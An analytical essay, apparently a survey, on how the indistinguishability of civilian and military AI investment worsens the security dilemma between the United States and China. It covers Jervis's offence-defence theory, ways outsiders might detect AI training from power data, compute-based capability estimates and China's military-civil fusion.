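# Indistinguishable Civilian and Military AI Investment and the Security Dilemma

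## The security dilemma and telling attack from defence

When a country builds a very large data centre for artificial intelligence (AI), a rival government has to judge what it is for. The owner may be a company that plans to rent out computing time to banks and drug makers, but an army could use the same specialised chips, which train and run AI models, to sort satellite images or break into computer networks. If the rival treats the data centre as ordinary business, it may find out too late that it was wrong. If it treats the data centre as an arms programme and starts one of its own, the first country will notice and have to make the same judgement about the rival's programme. The United States and China each face this choice about the other.

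A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) compared states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone but burglars. States seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the Germans could see that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever Britain had built it for.

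No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each state has to judge the others' intentions for itself. That judgement is never final because, as Jervis argues, governments cannot bind themselves or their successors. New leaders come to power, values shift, and opportunities arise. He wrote that even a perfect inspection system could not rule out the other side developing aggressive aims later.

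He illustrated the result with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well; if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, staying at the post means holding back from arms. Each likes best the outcome in which everyone holds back. Being armed alone comes next, then a general arms race, and last being unarmed while others arm. They share a first choice and can still miss it, because holding back makes sense only if the others probably will too. Jervis described the decision as a comparison of expected values. In symbols, with *p* for the estimated chance that the other side holds back, a state should hold back when

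*p* > (R − U) / [(R − U) + (H − A)]

where H is the value of everyone holding back, A of being armed alone, R of an arms race and U of being caught unarmed. Give these the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the state needs better than even odds. Drop the value of being caught unarmed from 1 to −7, and it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. This fear of exploitation, on Jervis's account, drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

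A spiral is a series of countermeasures between two states, each responding to the last, that leaves both more hostile or less secure. Jervis traced spirals partly to a failure of empathy. A security-seeking state, which wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe, tends to assume that everybody knows this. If the other side then arms in response, the state sees this as proof of aggression, because it believes an innocent party would have had nothing to fear. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, reasoned this way before the Senate in 1949. He suggested that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

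Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, found a gap in this account. If a weapon suits aggression and defence equally well, seeing a state build it should not change a rational observer's estimate of that state's motives, and uncertainty alone is no reason to assume the worst. A spiral between rational states needs something more, such as a suspicion that the builder already felt safe and so had no defensive reason to build. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite error when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances. Glaser also records Randall Schweller's objection that no security dilemma exists when one state really is expansionist, meaning that it would use force for territory or dominance even if it were safe.

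### The two variables and the four worlds

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offence–defence balance, which is whether it is easier and cheaper to attack or to defend with the means available. He divided it into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, a state can offset a rival's extra $100 billion with $50 billion, the rival then needs at most $25 billion to respond, and the race dies away. The timing question is whether, with the forces already in hand, a state does better to strike first or to absorb an attack. If striking first is better, an ordinary crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

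In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) describes ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. An example from his discussion of surprise attack shows why small changes matter so much when conquest is easy. Suppose a surprise strike turns a force ratio of 2 to 1 into 1 to 2. This changes little if attackers need a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, because neither side has it before or after the strike. But if they need only 1.5 to 1, the strike reverses which side can conquer the other. He adds that leaders who believe attack is strong will act as though it is, even when they are wrong, and that this belief is far more common than the reality.

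The other variable is offence–defence differentiation, or whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Jervis thought it mattered more than the offence–defence balance. He argued that an advantage for defence only eases the security dilemma, while clear differentiation nearly abolishes it, because a state can then protect itself without threatening others. He expected three benefits from differentiation, provided defence is at least as strong as attack. States that seek only security can recognise one another by what they buy. Aggression gives warning, because an attacker must first build and deploy the means of attack, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise. States can also agree to ban the weapons useful for attack and keep the rest, as Franklin Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933. Such treaties have been rare. Jervis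 cited the Washington naval agreements of the 1920s and the treaty against missile defences, and thought there were few others either because states do not always want to make others safe or because offensive and defensive weapons are hard to separate.

Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first in a crisis | A security dilemma, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
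| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable: little reason to buy the means of attack, and those who do give themselves away |

In the doubly dangerous world, security-seeking states buy the same arms as expansionist ones and, because attack is the best protection, behave like them too. Jervis knew of no case that fitted completely, though Europe before 1914 came near. He thought most of history fitted a different world, in which preparations look alike but defence has the advantage. Fortifications and obstacles usually favour the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that support them could also be used to attack. A state in this world cannot infer a rival's intentions from the kinds of weapons it buys, but it can learn something from the amount, and it can react slowly without much danger.

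When states can tell attack from defence but attack has the advantage, they watch one another closely and may raise false alarms. If the advantage is large enough, even a state that wants only safety may attack first. Jervis imagined a nuclear standoff in which both sides relied on missile submarines and both had become very good at finding them. He thought the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if decision makers had understood their own technology. The same Europe was his nearest case of the doubly dangerous world, because the general staffs believed attack had the advantage when trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender.

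In his account, the worst world requires both that preparations for attack and defence look alike and that attack has the advantage. Without the second condition, security-seeking states can quite likely coexist, provided that they are roughly equal in power and do not demand extravagant amounts of safety. An ambiguous data centre meets at most the first condition, and whether AI meets the second is disputed. *Deception and Detection* (2026), for example, argues that in cyber operations the technology favours the defender.

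### Two lines that are easy to confuse

Jervis was writing about forces that everyone knew were military. He hardly asked whether something is military at all, which is a question that a commercial data centre raises.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost every technology fits this definition to some degree, so the label alone is of little use. Technologies vary in their distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe adapted this idea from the older theory's concept of differentiation, which concerns telling attack from defence, because that theory had concentrated on military technology and left out the civilian side. A technology's military and civilian uses may be easy to tell apart even when its offensive and defensive uses are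 not, and the reverse is also possible.

Vaynman and Volpe note that in the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian launch centres kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground and looked radically different from the silos that the armed forces dug at isolated ranges. A silo was therefore easy to identify as military. But the long-range missile inside could be used to answer an attack by destroying cities, or to begin a war by destroying the other side's missiles, and Jervis concluded that intentions were very hard to infer from such a force.

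Russia adopted a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, so an invader's trains could not simply continue across the border, and Russian trains had the same problem going the other way. Jervis counts the gauge among purely defensive measures. But the same rails carry both grain and troops, so an observer who sees a line being built cannot easily tell whether it is for civilian or military use.

A rival ultimately wants to know whether the other country is preparing to attack, and finding out whether a given building is civilian answers only part of that question. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a data centre does military work at 40 per cent, and the chance that such work would support attack rather than defence at 50 per cent. The chance that the building supports an attack is then 20 per cent. Proof that the work is civilian lowers that figure to zero, at least until someone converts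 the building. Proof that it is military raises the figure to 50 per cent, and the analyst still can't tell whether the work is for attack or defence, which is the same problem a missile silo presents.

Jervis touched on civilian uses in one passage, where he wrote that transport works alarm rivals more when they have no commercial value, because only a military reason for them remains. In 1906 Britain used a similar argument to reject a Russian protest about British activities in a part of Persia. It said the district could matter to Russia only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier or put pressure on Britain. A data centre with paying customers has commercial value, and its owner can point to those customers whether or not it also has military aims.

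### Does the line between attack and defence exist?

Long before Jervis, diplomats argued over whether weapons for attack can be told from weapons for defence. At the disarmament talks between the wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at, and the French foreign minister held that only a country's intentions could settle the question. Jervis accepts much of their argument. Tanks led the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries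 of Central Europe would start to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

Jervis answers that the theory needs only differences of degree. Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, had told the same talks that some weapons were clearly offensive or defensive even though no fine line could be drawn. Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep others out of a state's land but cannot enter theirs, so immobility suggests that a weapon is defensive and dependence on surprise suggests that it is offensive. Tanks count as offensive by this test, because France would not have needed them if Germany had none, whereas Germany needed them to break the French lines even if France had none. It is also easier to judge a whole force than a single weapon. A state with a strong line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them is not much of a threat, however one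 classifies any one gun.

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, defends the theory differently, arguing that it does not depend on classifying weapons. In the version closest to Jervis's, the balance is a matter of cost, and Lynn-Jones imagines measuring it at a US Army training ground. One commander would get a fixed sum to buy a defence, and the attacker would get more and more money until the attack succeeded in, for example, 90 per cent of the exercises. The balance would be measured by how much the attacker needed, and repeating the test each year would show the trend. This supports the idea of a measurable balance but does much less to support differentiation. If observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones, security-seeking states cannot recognise one another by what they buy, however cheap defence may be. Lynn-Jones thinks that some items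 can be classified, such as bridging equipment for crossing rivers in enemy country, which is useful almost only to an attacker. But he is unsure whether any state has ever managed to signal peaceful aims by adopting a defensive posture.

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that offensive realists, who think the lack of a world authority pushes states towards expansion, regard signals of defensive intent as hopeless because an aggressor has every incentive to mislead. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the distinction between attack and defence in cyber operations "entirely empty", because American defenders follow a strategy of "defend forward" and their forward moves can look just like an attack.

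Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared broad historical periods and found, by Glaser's account, that the frequency of war contradicted the simpler predictions of offence-defence theory. Fearon argues that easy conquest should also make states careful, because a war could then destroy them. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history have reasoned this way, and his own case studies, of Europe and the United States since 1789 and of ancient China, support the theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage. As attack grows stronger, their welfare falls and then recovers, whereas the usual view is that it only falls. All of this work concerns the offence-defence balance. There is even less evidence on differentiation, the variable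 that an ambiguous data centre affects most directly, and it consists mostly of Jervis's examples.

His tests also give odd results when applied to a data centre. The building cannot move, which would suggest defence if it were a fortress. But a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy to a ship, a headquarters or a drone on the other side of the world. To judge whether the computing serves attack or defence, a rival would have to examine the units and weapons that use what the data centre produces.

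## What outsiders can see of another country's AI

Foreign governments can rarely examine the military units that use an AI model. They can more easily see earlier stages, such as chip shipments, a building site beside a power line, and sometimes a finished model that anyone can try. How much these reveal about military use depends on how distinguishable AI is. Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology's distinguishability by four attributes.

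Four attributes of a technology affect how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. The first is its physical properties, such as size, shape and materials. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a warship from a freighter, but some germs that could serve as weapons also have peaceful uses and are too small to see. The second is the development path. If military and civilian versions come from the same equipment and methods, an outsider who watches the work in progress learns little about its purpose. The third is deployment patterns, meaning where and how owners use the technology, which distinguished the missile silos of the 1970s from civilian launch pads. The last is how quickly an owner could convert a civilian capability to military use, since a slow conversion gives other countries time to notice.

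Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart on most of these measures. Both use the same chips and go through the same long, expensive general training. Converting the software from one use to the other can take little time. Deployment varies more, since a model inside a missile is much easier to recognise as military than one that answers questions over the internet.

Vaynman and Volpe's second dimension is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. They judge it by the range of tasks the technology performs and by how cheap each extra unit is, and they rate the two realms separately. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but hardly any civilian ones apart from avalanche control. Outsiders have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more about the owner when the technology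 is highly integrated. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks, but an inspector with access to a widely used AI system might learn about weapons, supply lines and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and arms control nearly always failed in their historical cases with that combination. This is a forecast, because their data covered 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms and left out components such as microprocessors.

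*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applied the idea to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey works for OpenAI, which makes such models. The paper examines four factors: a model's inputs (compute, data and algorithms), its capabilities, its use cases (including the software and hardware around it) and its deployment (who uses it and under what rules). Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for military hardware. These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements, but it is plausible that military use becomes easier to recognise as a model gets closer to being part of a weapon.

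Hickey lists four things an observer would need to establish about a country's compute, each with less evidence available than the one before: where the chips are, whether they are used for foundation models, whether they train models or run finished ones, and whether their purpose is civilian or military.

### Chips

*Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief from CFG, argues that chips, as physical goods, are easier to trace than data or algorithms, which people can copy at no cost. Hickey points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that it has few customers.

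Outsiders can also estimate how many chips leave the factories. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Chip counts alone understate the growth in computing power because the newer TPUs are more powerful. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled over the same period, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick.

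None of this shows what buyers do with the chips. When CFG wrote its brief, several American universities had announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100s for research, and the InfiniBand networking equipment that links chips in AI clusters also moves data around corporate databases. Hickey thought armies would often want different chips, because equipment in the field needs to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on commercial chips in an ordinary building, so the type of chip wouldn't distinguish them from civilian work.

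A country's total compute is an even poorer guide. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A country could therefore add many chips without its best developers getting any of them.

### Data centres and their power supply

Satellite pictures show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and substation, and planning documents often give its electrical capacity. An outsider can use that capacity to estimate how many chips the site could power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the consumption of one current Nvidia system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack. Each rack holds 72 chips, so a site with a permit for 100 megawatts of computing equipment could power between 435 and 526 racks, or about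 31,000 to 38,000 chips.

The true number could fall well outside that range, because the observer may have guessed the wrong chip and equipment doesn't always draw its rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers with H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training, 18 per cent below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. It also cites a study of how far operators can overbook a power supply, assuming that servers won't all peak at once. The margin was about 3 per cent for servers that train models and 21 per cent for servers that run finished ones, so the number of servers on a given power supply depends partly on what they do.

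Little published work seems to check these outside estimates against owners' records, so their accuracy is hard to judge. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024, a rate that more than triples the record each year.

Hickey suggested that satellites and other sensors could detect that a site is training a large model from its heavy use of power and water and its waste heat. This has a physical basis. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the load from running finished models varies with users' requests. But a company may do both on one site, and a heat image doesn't identify the customer.

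### Training and everyday running

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. In 2026 three groups of researchers tested whether someone could tell if a particular computation in a data centre was training or inference. Each group needed more access than a satellite provides.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose detecting large training runs by metering the power supply of the whole facility. In these runs the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, provided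 the meter took at least two readings a second. An inspector would need to install a meter on the site and keep the owner from tampering with it, but would not have to open a server. Any other load with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five workloads unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that had not been used to build it. It could identify training mainly by the distinct electrical pattern produced when the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each step. The method requires physical access to the server and probably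 a continuous presence on the site, and nobody has yet shown that it works on other chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training without extra instruments. The method uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy. But an owner who controls the machine could send false readings, so the method works against a dishonest owner only if the hardware protects the readings. In all three experiments, some forms of deliberate disguise made training harder to detect, though they generally slowed it or required extra computing.

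An accurate test can still produce many false alarms when what an inspector is looking for is rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's basic test, the software caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work. Suppose an inspector collects 10,000 recordings, of which 100 come from training. The software would flag about 99 of those and about 300 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alarms would be false. The inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more training runs.

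Even a method that detected AI training perfectly would not show whether the training was for military use. The researchers sorted computing into training, inference and other tasks such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency, but none of them tried to separate civilian from military work. Armies and shops both train and run models, and the power readings could look the same whether a training run produced a shopping assistant or a system that recognises tanks.

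### Judging capability from hardware

Outsiders who cannot see a model's purpose may still try to judge how capable it is, usually by the number of operations used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives several reasons for using this number, including that developers can estimate it before training starts and that the companies that rent out the chips can confirm it without revealing trade secrets. It also calls the number an imperfect proxy for risk. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

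In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that people often overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic had earlier contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not in the 10<sup>26</sup> class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction by Mollick reproduced in Willison (2025).

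*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread begun on 5 December, shows how such estimates go wrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, cut an earlier guess of the compute used to train some of Anthropic's Opus models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000, after revising assumptions about the number format used in training, how fully the chips were used, and how much text the model was trained on relative to its size. Outsiders cannot observe any of these directly. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic had written "most", so its largest models may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

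These overestimates could lead a rival to underestimate what a given amount of hardware can do. For example, an analyst might believe that a model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and see a foreign company with enough chips for 10<sup>26</sup> a year. The analyst would conclude that the company is three years away from matching the model. If the model really took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the company knows the same methods, it is one year away.

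Training also takes little hardware compared with what the industry produces. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days. Those chips have roughly 1.5 per cent of the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter. A huge data centre is therefore poor evidence that its owner has an advanced model, and a country without such a data centre may still have an advanced model.

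Hardware still limits what a developer can train, but the limit moves as methods improve, and developers keep those methods secret. Capability also depends on which stage of training the computing operations go into, and a single total doesn't show this. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. That extra stage probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for the general training of an earlier model, GPT-4o, but each operation seems to have added far more capability.

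### Finished models and their users

Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, including a foreign intelligence agency. Tests can measure how well it writes code or plans a long project. They are much less useful for finding out whether it is meant for civilian or military use because, as Hickey argues, the same abilities serve both. Military strategy and running a business both require long-term planning, for example. The more general a model is, the less outsiders can infer from its abilities about what its makers intend. Hickey also notes that developers tend to test civilian models in the open and military ones in secret.

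Converting a civilian model to military use can begin with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on specialised data. A model that already recognises objects might learn to spot missile movements in satellite images. Fine-tuning requires far less data and money than the original training. If outsiders could get hold of the data, they could infer more about its purpose from a collection of missile photographs than from billions of web pages. The finished weights are also hard to track, because someone can copy them out of a building unnoticed.

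The rest of the conversion is slower, because an army has to test the model under military conditions, connect it to existing equipment and teach people to use it. Hickey expresses the overall effect as the ratio *y*/*x*, where *y* is the percentage improvement in military capability that results from an *x* per cent improvement in civilian models. A value near 1 means that civilian progress carries over almost fully to military capability. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, mainly because the models of the time were too unreliable for most military work. That obstacle shrinks as models become more reliable.

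Released models also lag behind the ones that companies keep to themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included results for three models that the company had not released. 机器之心 reported on the article within hours and highlighted the newest of the three, which was well ahead of anything the company sold. Readers in China learned this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It gives figures on, for example, how the company divides its compute, but a suspicious government would want some way to check them.

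According to Hickey, whether a system is military depends on who is using it. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could plan them for an army, and only the account holder and the data would differ. Outsiders learn about users mainly from contracts, official statements and leaks. AI may help them, because models can search far more satellite images and documents than human analysts can. But it also makes convincing forgeries easy to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

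### A data centre with 5 per cent military use

The owner of a commercial data centre with 100,000 chips in Vera Rubin racks could stop using 5,000 of them for customers and give them to the army. The army would use them to run a language model that summarises intelligence reports and compares plans for moving troops. Those 5,000 chips are more than sixteen times the largest university holding that CFG mentioned.

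The site's racks need between 264 and 319 megawatts, depending on which end of the published range applies. The army's share is 13 to 16 megawatts. The 55-megawatt uncertainty about the racks alone is more than three times as large. The chips were also already running, so total consumption hardly changes. Mixing jobs on a large site makes small changes even harder to see. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modelled training and inference on a shared pool of chips and found that combining them evens out total demand.

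| Layer | What changes | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing; the owner already had them | The same shipments and purchases as before |
| Building and power | Almost nothing | The same buildings, permits and power lines |
| Training | Perhaps a short fine-tuning run on military documents | Little, even with a meter on the site; Kimpson and colleagues treat small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background |
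| Finished model | The army may get a private version | Nothing from tests of the public version |
| Deployment | New users, new data, stricter access rules | A contract, a leak, or new security arrangements |

Devices that detect training would not help much either. Answering customers and comparing troop movements are both inference, so a probe on every one of the 5,000 chips would give the same result before and after the change. An analyst who put the chance of military work at 40 per cent would have no reason to revise it after studying the chips, the building and the power supply, which would look the same either way. Only the bottom row of the table offers much evidence, and a government is more likely to get it from documents and informants than from satellites.

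### Where military use leaves traces

Weapons are the clearest exception. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable because it is specialised and because outsiders can watch how an army tests and positions it. The paper's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose software and interceptors can counter short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to place Aegis in the Black Sea because it would have done little against Russian missiles. Russia could infer something about the system's purpose from its limits, which it could not have done with a general-purpose model.

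Models on board a weapon also face constraints that models in a data centre do not. A drone cannot always wait for an answer from a distant server, so it carries its own chips, and its size and weight limit how powerful those chips can be. It needs navigation software more than software for writing reports. Outsiders can see these differences in purchases of parts or in a captured aircraft. The differences are less useful for telling military from civilian small drones because, as Vaynman and Volpe note, many military drones look just like civilian ones.

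Specialised software is harder to see than a missile but easier to identify than a general model. Hickey mentions two American products, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, that users were testing for battlefield assessment and planning. A product like this needs military data, military testers and connections to command systems, and some of that becomes public. A foreign observer may then know that the software exists and roughly what it does, but not which units rely on it.

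Armed forces keep secret data on classified networks, separate from the public internet, so an AI model that works with this data has to run on those networks too. That can require guarded rooms, dedicated servers and staff with security clearances, which may be mentioned in construction notices or job advertisements. However, the same network could serve a pay office or a team that selects targets, so this evidence suggests a military user but gives little indication of whether the use is for attack or defence.

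Foreign observers can learn more once a military deploys an AI system in the field, because a unit that practises with it has to bring out its vehicles, sensors and radio links, and observers can watch what it rehearses. But by then much of the conversion from civilian to military use has already happened, and a rival has little time left to respond.

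## How commercial and military AI are joined in the United States and China

Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, yet the United States worries less about that than about China's technological rise over the past decade. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses this contrast to argue that a technology's properties alone cannot explain how threatening it looks. Governments also consider which country owns it and how easily that country's armed forces could obtain it. The example is not conclusive, because Taiwan is also a friend of the United States and far too small to threaten it. But a rival could well view two identical data centres differently if technology companies often worked for the military in one host country and seldom did in the other.

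### Kot's two dimensions

In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot treats distinguishability as a property of technologies, companies and whole countries. For technologies, Kot borrows Hickey's four factors. For a company, an outsider would look at its ties to the armed forces and the state's influence over it. Signs of military ties include the share of revenue from defence customers, joint research projects, and directors who have had military careers. Signs of state influence include shareholdings, subsidies, former officials in senior posts, and "golden shares", which can give a government a veto even if it owns little of the company. A company can have one without the other, since a state-owned company may make only consumer goods and a private one may make only weapons.

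Judging companies one at a time is slow and easy to evade. If a government cuts off a company that supplies a foreign army, someone can register a new company and carry on until investigators catch up. Kot argues that once officials believe this is normal in a country, they stop judging companies individually and restrict the whole country. The thesis tests this idea against the history of American export controls on China.

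One of Kot's two dimensions for a country is civil-military integration, which is how far its defence and civilian industries share technology, factories and staff. (Vaynman and Volpe's "integration" is different, because it describes how widely people use a single technology.) Kot looks for three indicators:

- a national strategy for joining the two sectors, with a body to coordinate it;
- "spin-on", when the armed forces adopt technology that companies developed for the market;
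- "spin-off", when defence enterprises turn themselves into commercial companies but keep their old connections.

The other dimension is the state's hold over firms. Kot considers how much the state steers the economy through planning, industrial policy and its own capital, who controls company boards, whether the law obliges companies to serve state goals, and how much power officials have to interfere in deals. At one extreme, companies answer mainly to shareholders and raise money on global markets. At the other, state banks lend to them cheaply and people close to the government run them. Kot warns that sorting the United States and China into these two types risks a false dichotomy.

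Kot found no agreed way to measure civil-military integration and drew the indicators partly from the Chinese case, so they may fit China better than other countries. The state's hold over firms also has more to do with whether their assets could be converted to military use than with how those assets are used now. An observer who knows for certain that a company's data centre serves only online shoppers today might still fear that the government will take it over later.

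Kot applied the indicators in detail only to China and studied how Americans see China. Kot gives two reasons for this choice: the United States has more control over how far the competition escalates, and Chinese suspicion of the United States has varied less over time. The indicators can also be applied to the United States.

### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian firms, research and technology into military modernisation, and military resources into civilian development. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up a central commission to run it, with himself as head. Kot cites legal reforms that let civilian companies take part in military procurement, and a central clearing house for procurement notices, as signs that the armed forces want to absorb civilian innovations.

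The Chinese state also has a strong hold over firms. Kot describes the economy as "state-permeated capitalism", in which officials use formal and informal methods to direct private as well as state capital. Many private companies have Communist Party cells. A 2017 national intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

However, Kot points out that a national strategy is an unreliable sign of how closely a country's army and industry are joined, because a government that needs a commission to bring them together may be starting with the two far apart. Kot cites research by Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on the Chinese defence industry, which finds that the American system is larger and more mature than the Chinese one and mixes public and private institutions more deeply. Chinese planners have treated the American system as both a threat and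 a model since the late 1990s.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has twice used the Chinese military's procurement records to find out who supplies it with AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, of which 60.8 per cent, or about 166, were private firms.

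CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025, used a much larger dataset of 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. It found that the established defence sector led this procurement, but that newer vendors and research institutions outside it also seemed to matter a good deal. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*, the notices named 1,560 organisations that won at least one award. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won more than one.

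Of the 1,560 organisations that won awards, 338 won more than one. If every notice had one winner, these 338 won 1,635 awards, which is 57 per cent of the total and nearly five each. The other 1,222 organisations won one award each. The figures suggest a market with many occasional sellers and a small core of regular ones.

The two studies' findings can both be true. Private firms were the majority of suppliers in one and the established defence sector led in the other, but a majority of suppliers need not win a majority of contracts. If each of the 166 private firms in the 2021 study had won one contract, the other 107 suppliers would have won 177 of the 343, or just over half. Neither study covers secret purchases, and counting contracts gives a small software licence the same weight as a large command system.

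The Chinese military has also taken an interest in commercial language models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military chatbot from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also releases its models for download. The tenders show only what PLA units wanted to buy. But an army can run a downloaded model on its own machines without the consent or knowledge of the developer, which may be from another country. For such models, it therefore hardly matters how independent the developer is from the state.

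### How far fusion falls short

After about a decade of military-civil fusion as a national strategy, China's old defence firms still led in AI procurement. Kania and Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that the policy was still more an aspiration than a working system, and that American officials tended to overstate how completely it had merged the civilian and military sectors. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read Chinese military and defence journals and found that contributors worried about poor data, weak networks and AI systems that commanders might not be able to trust.

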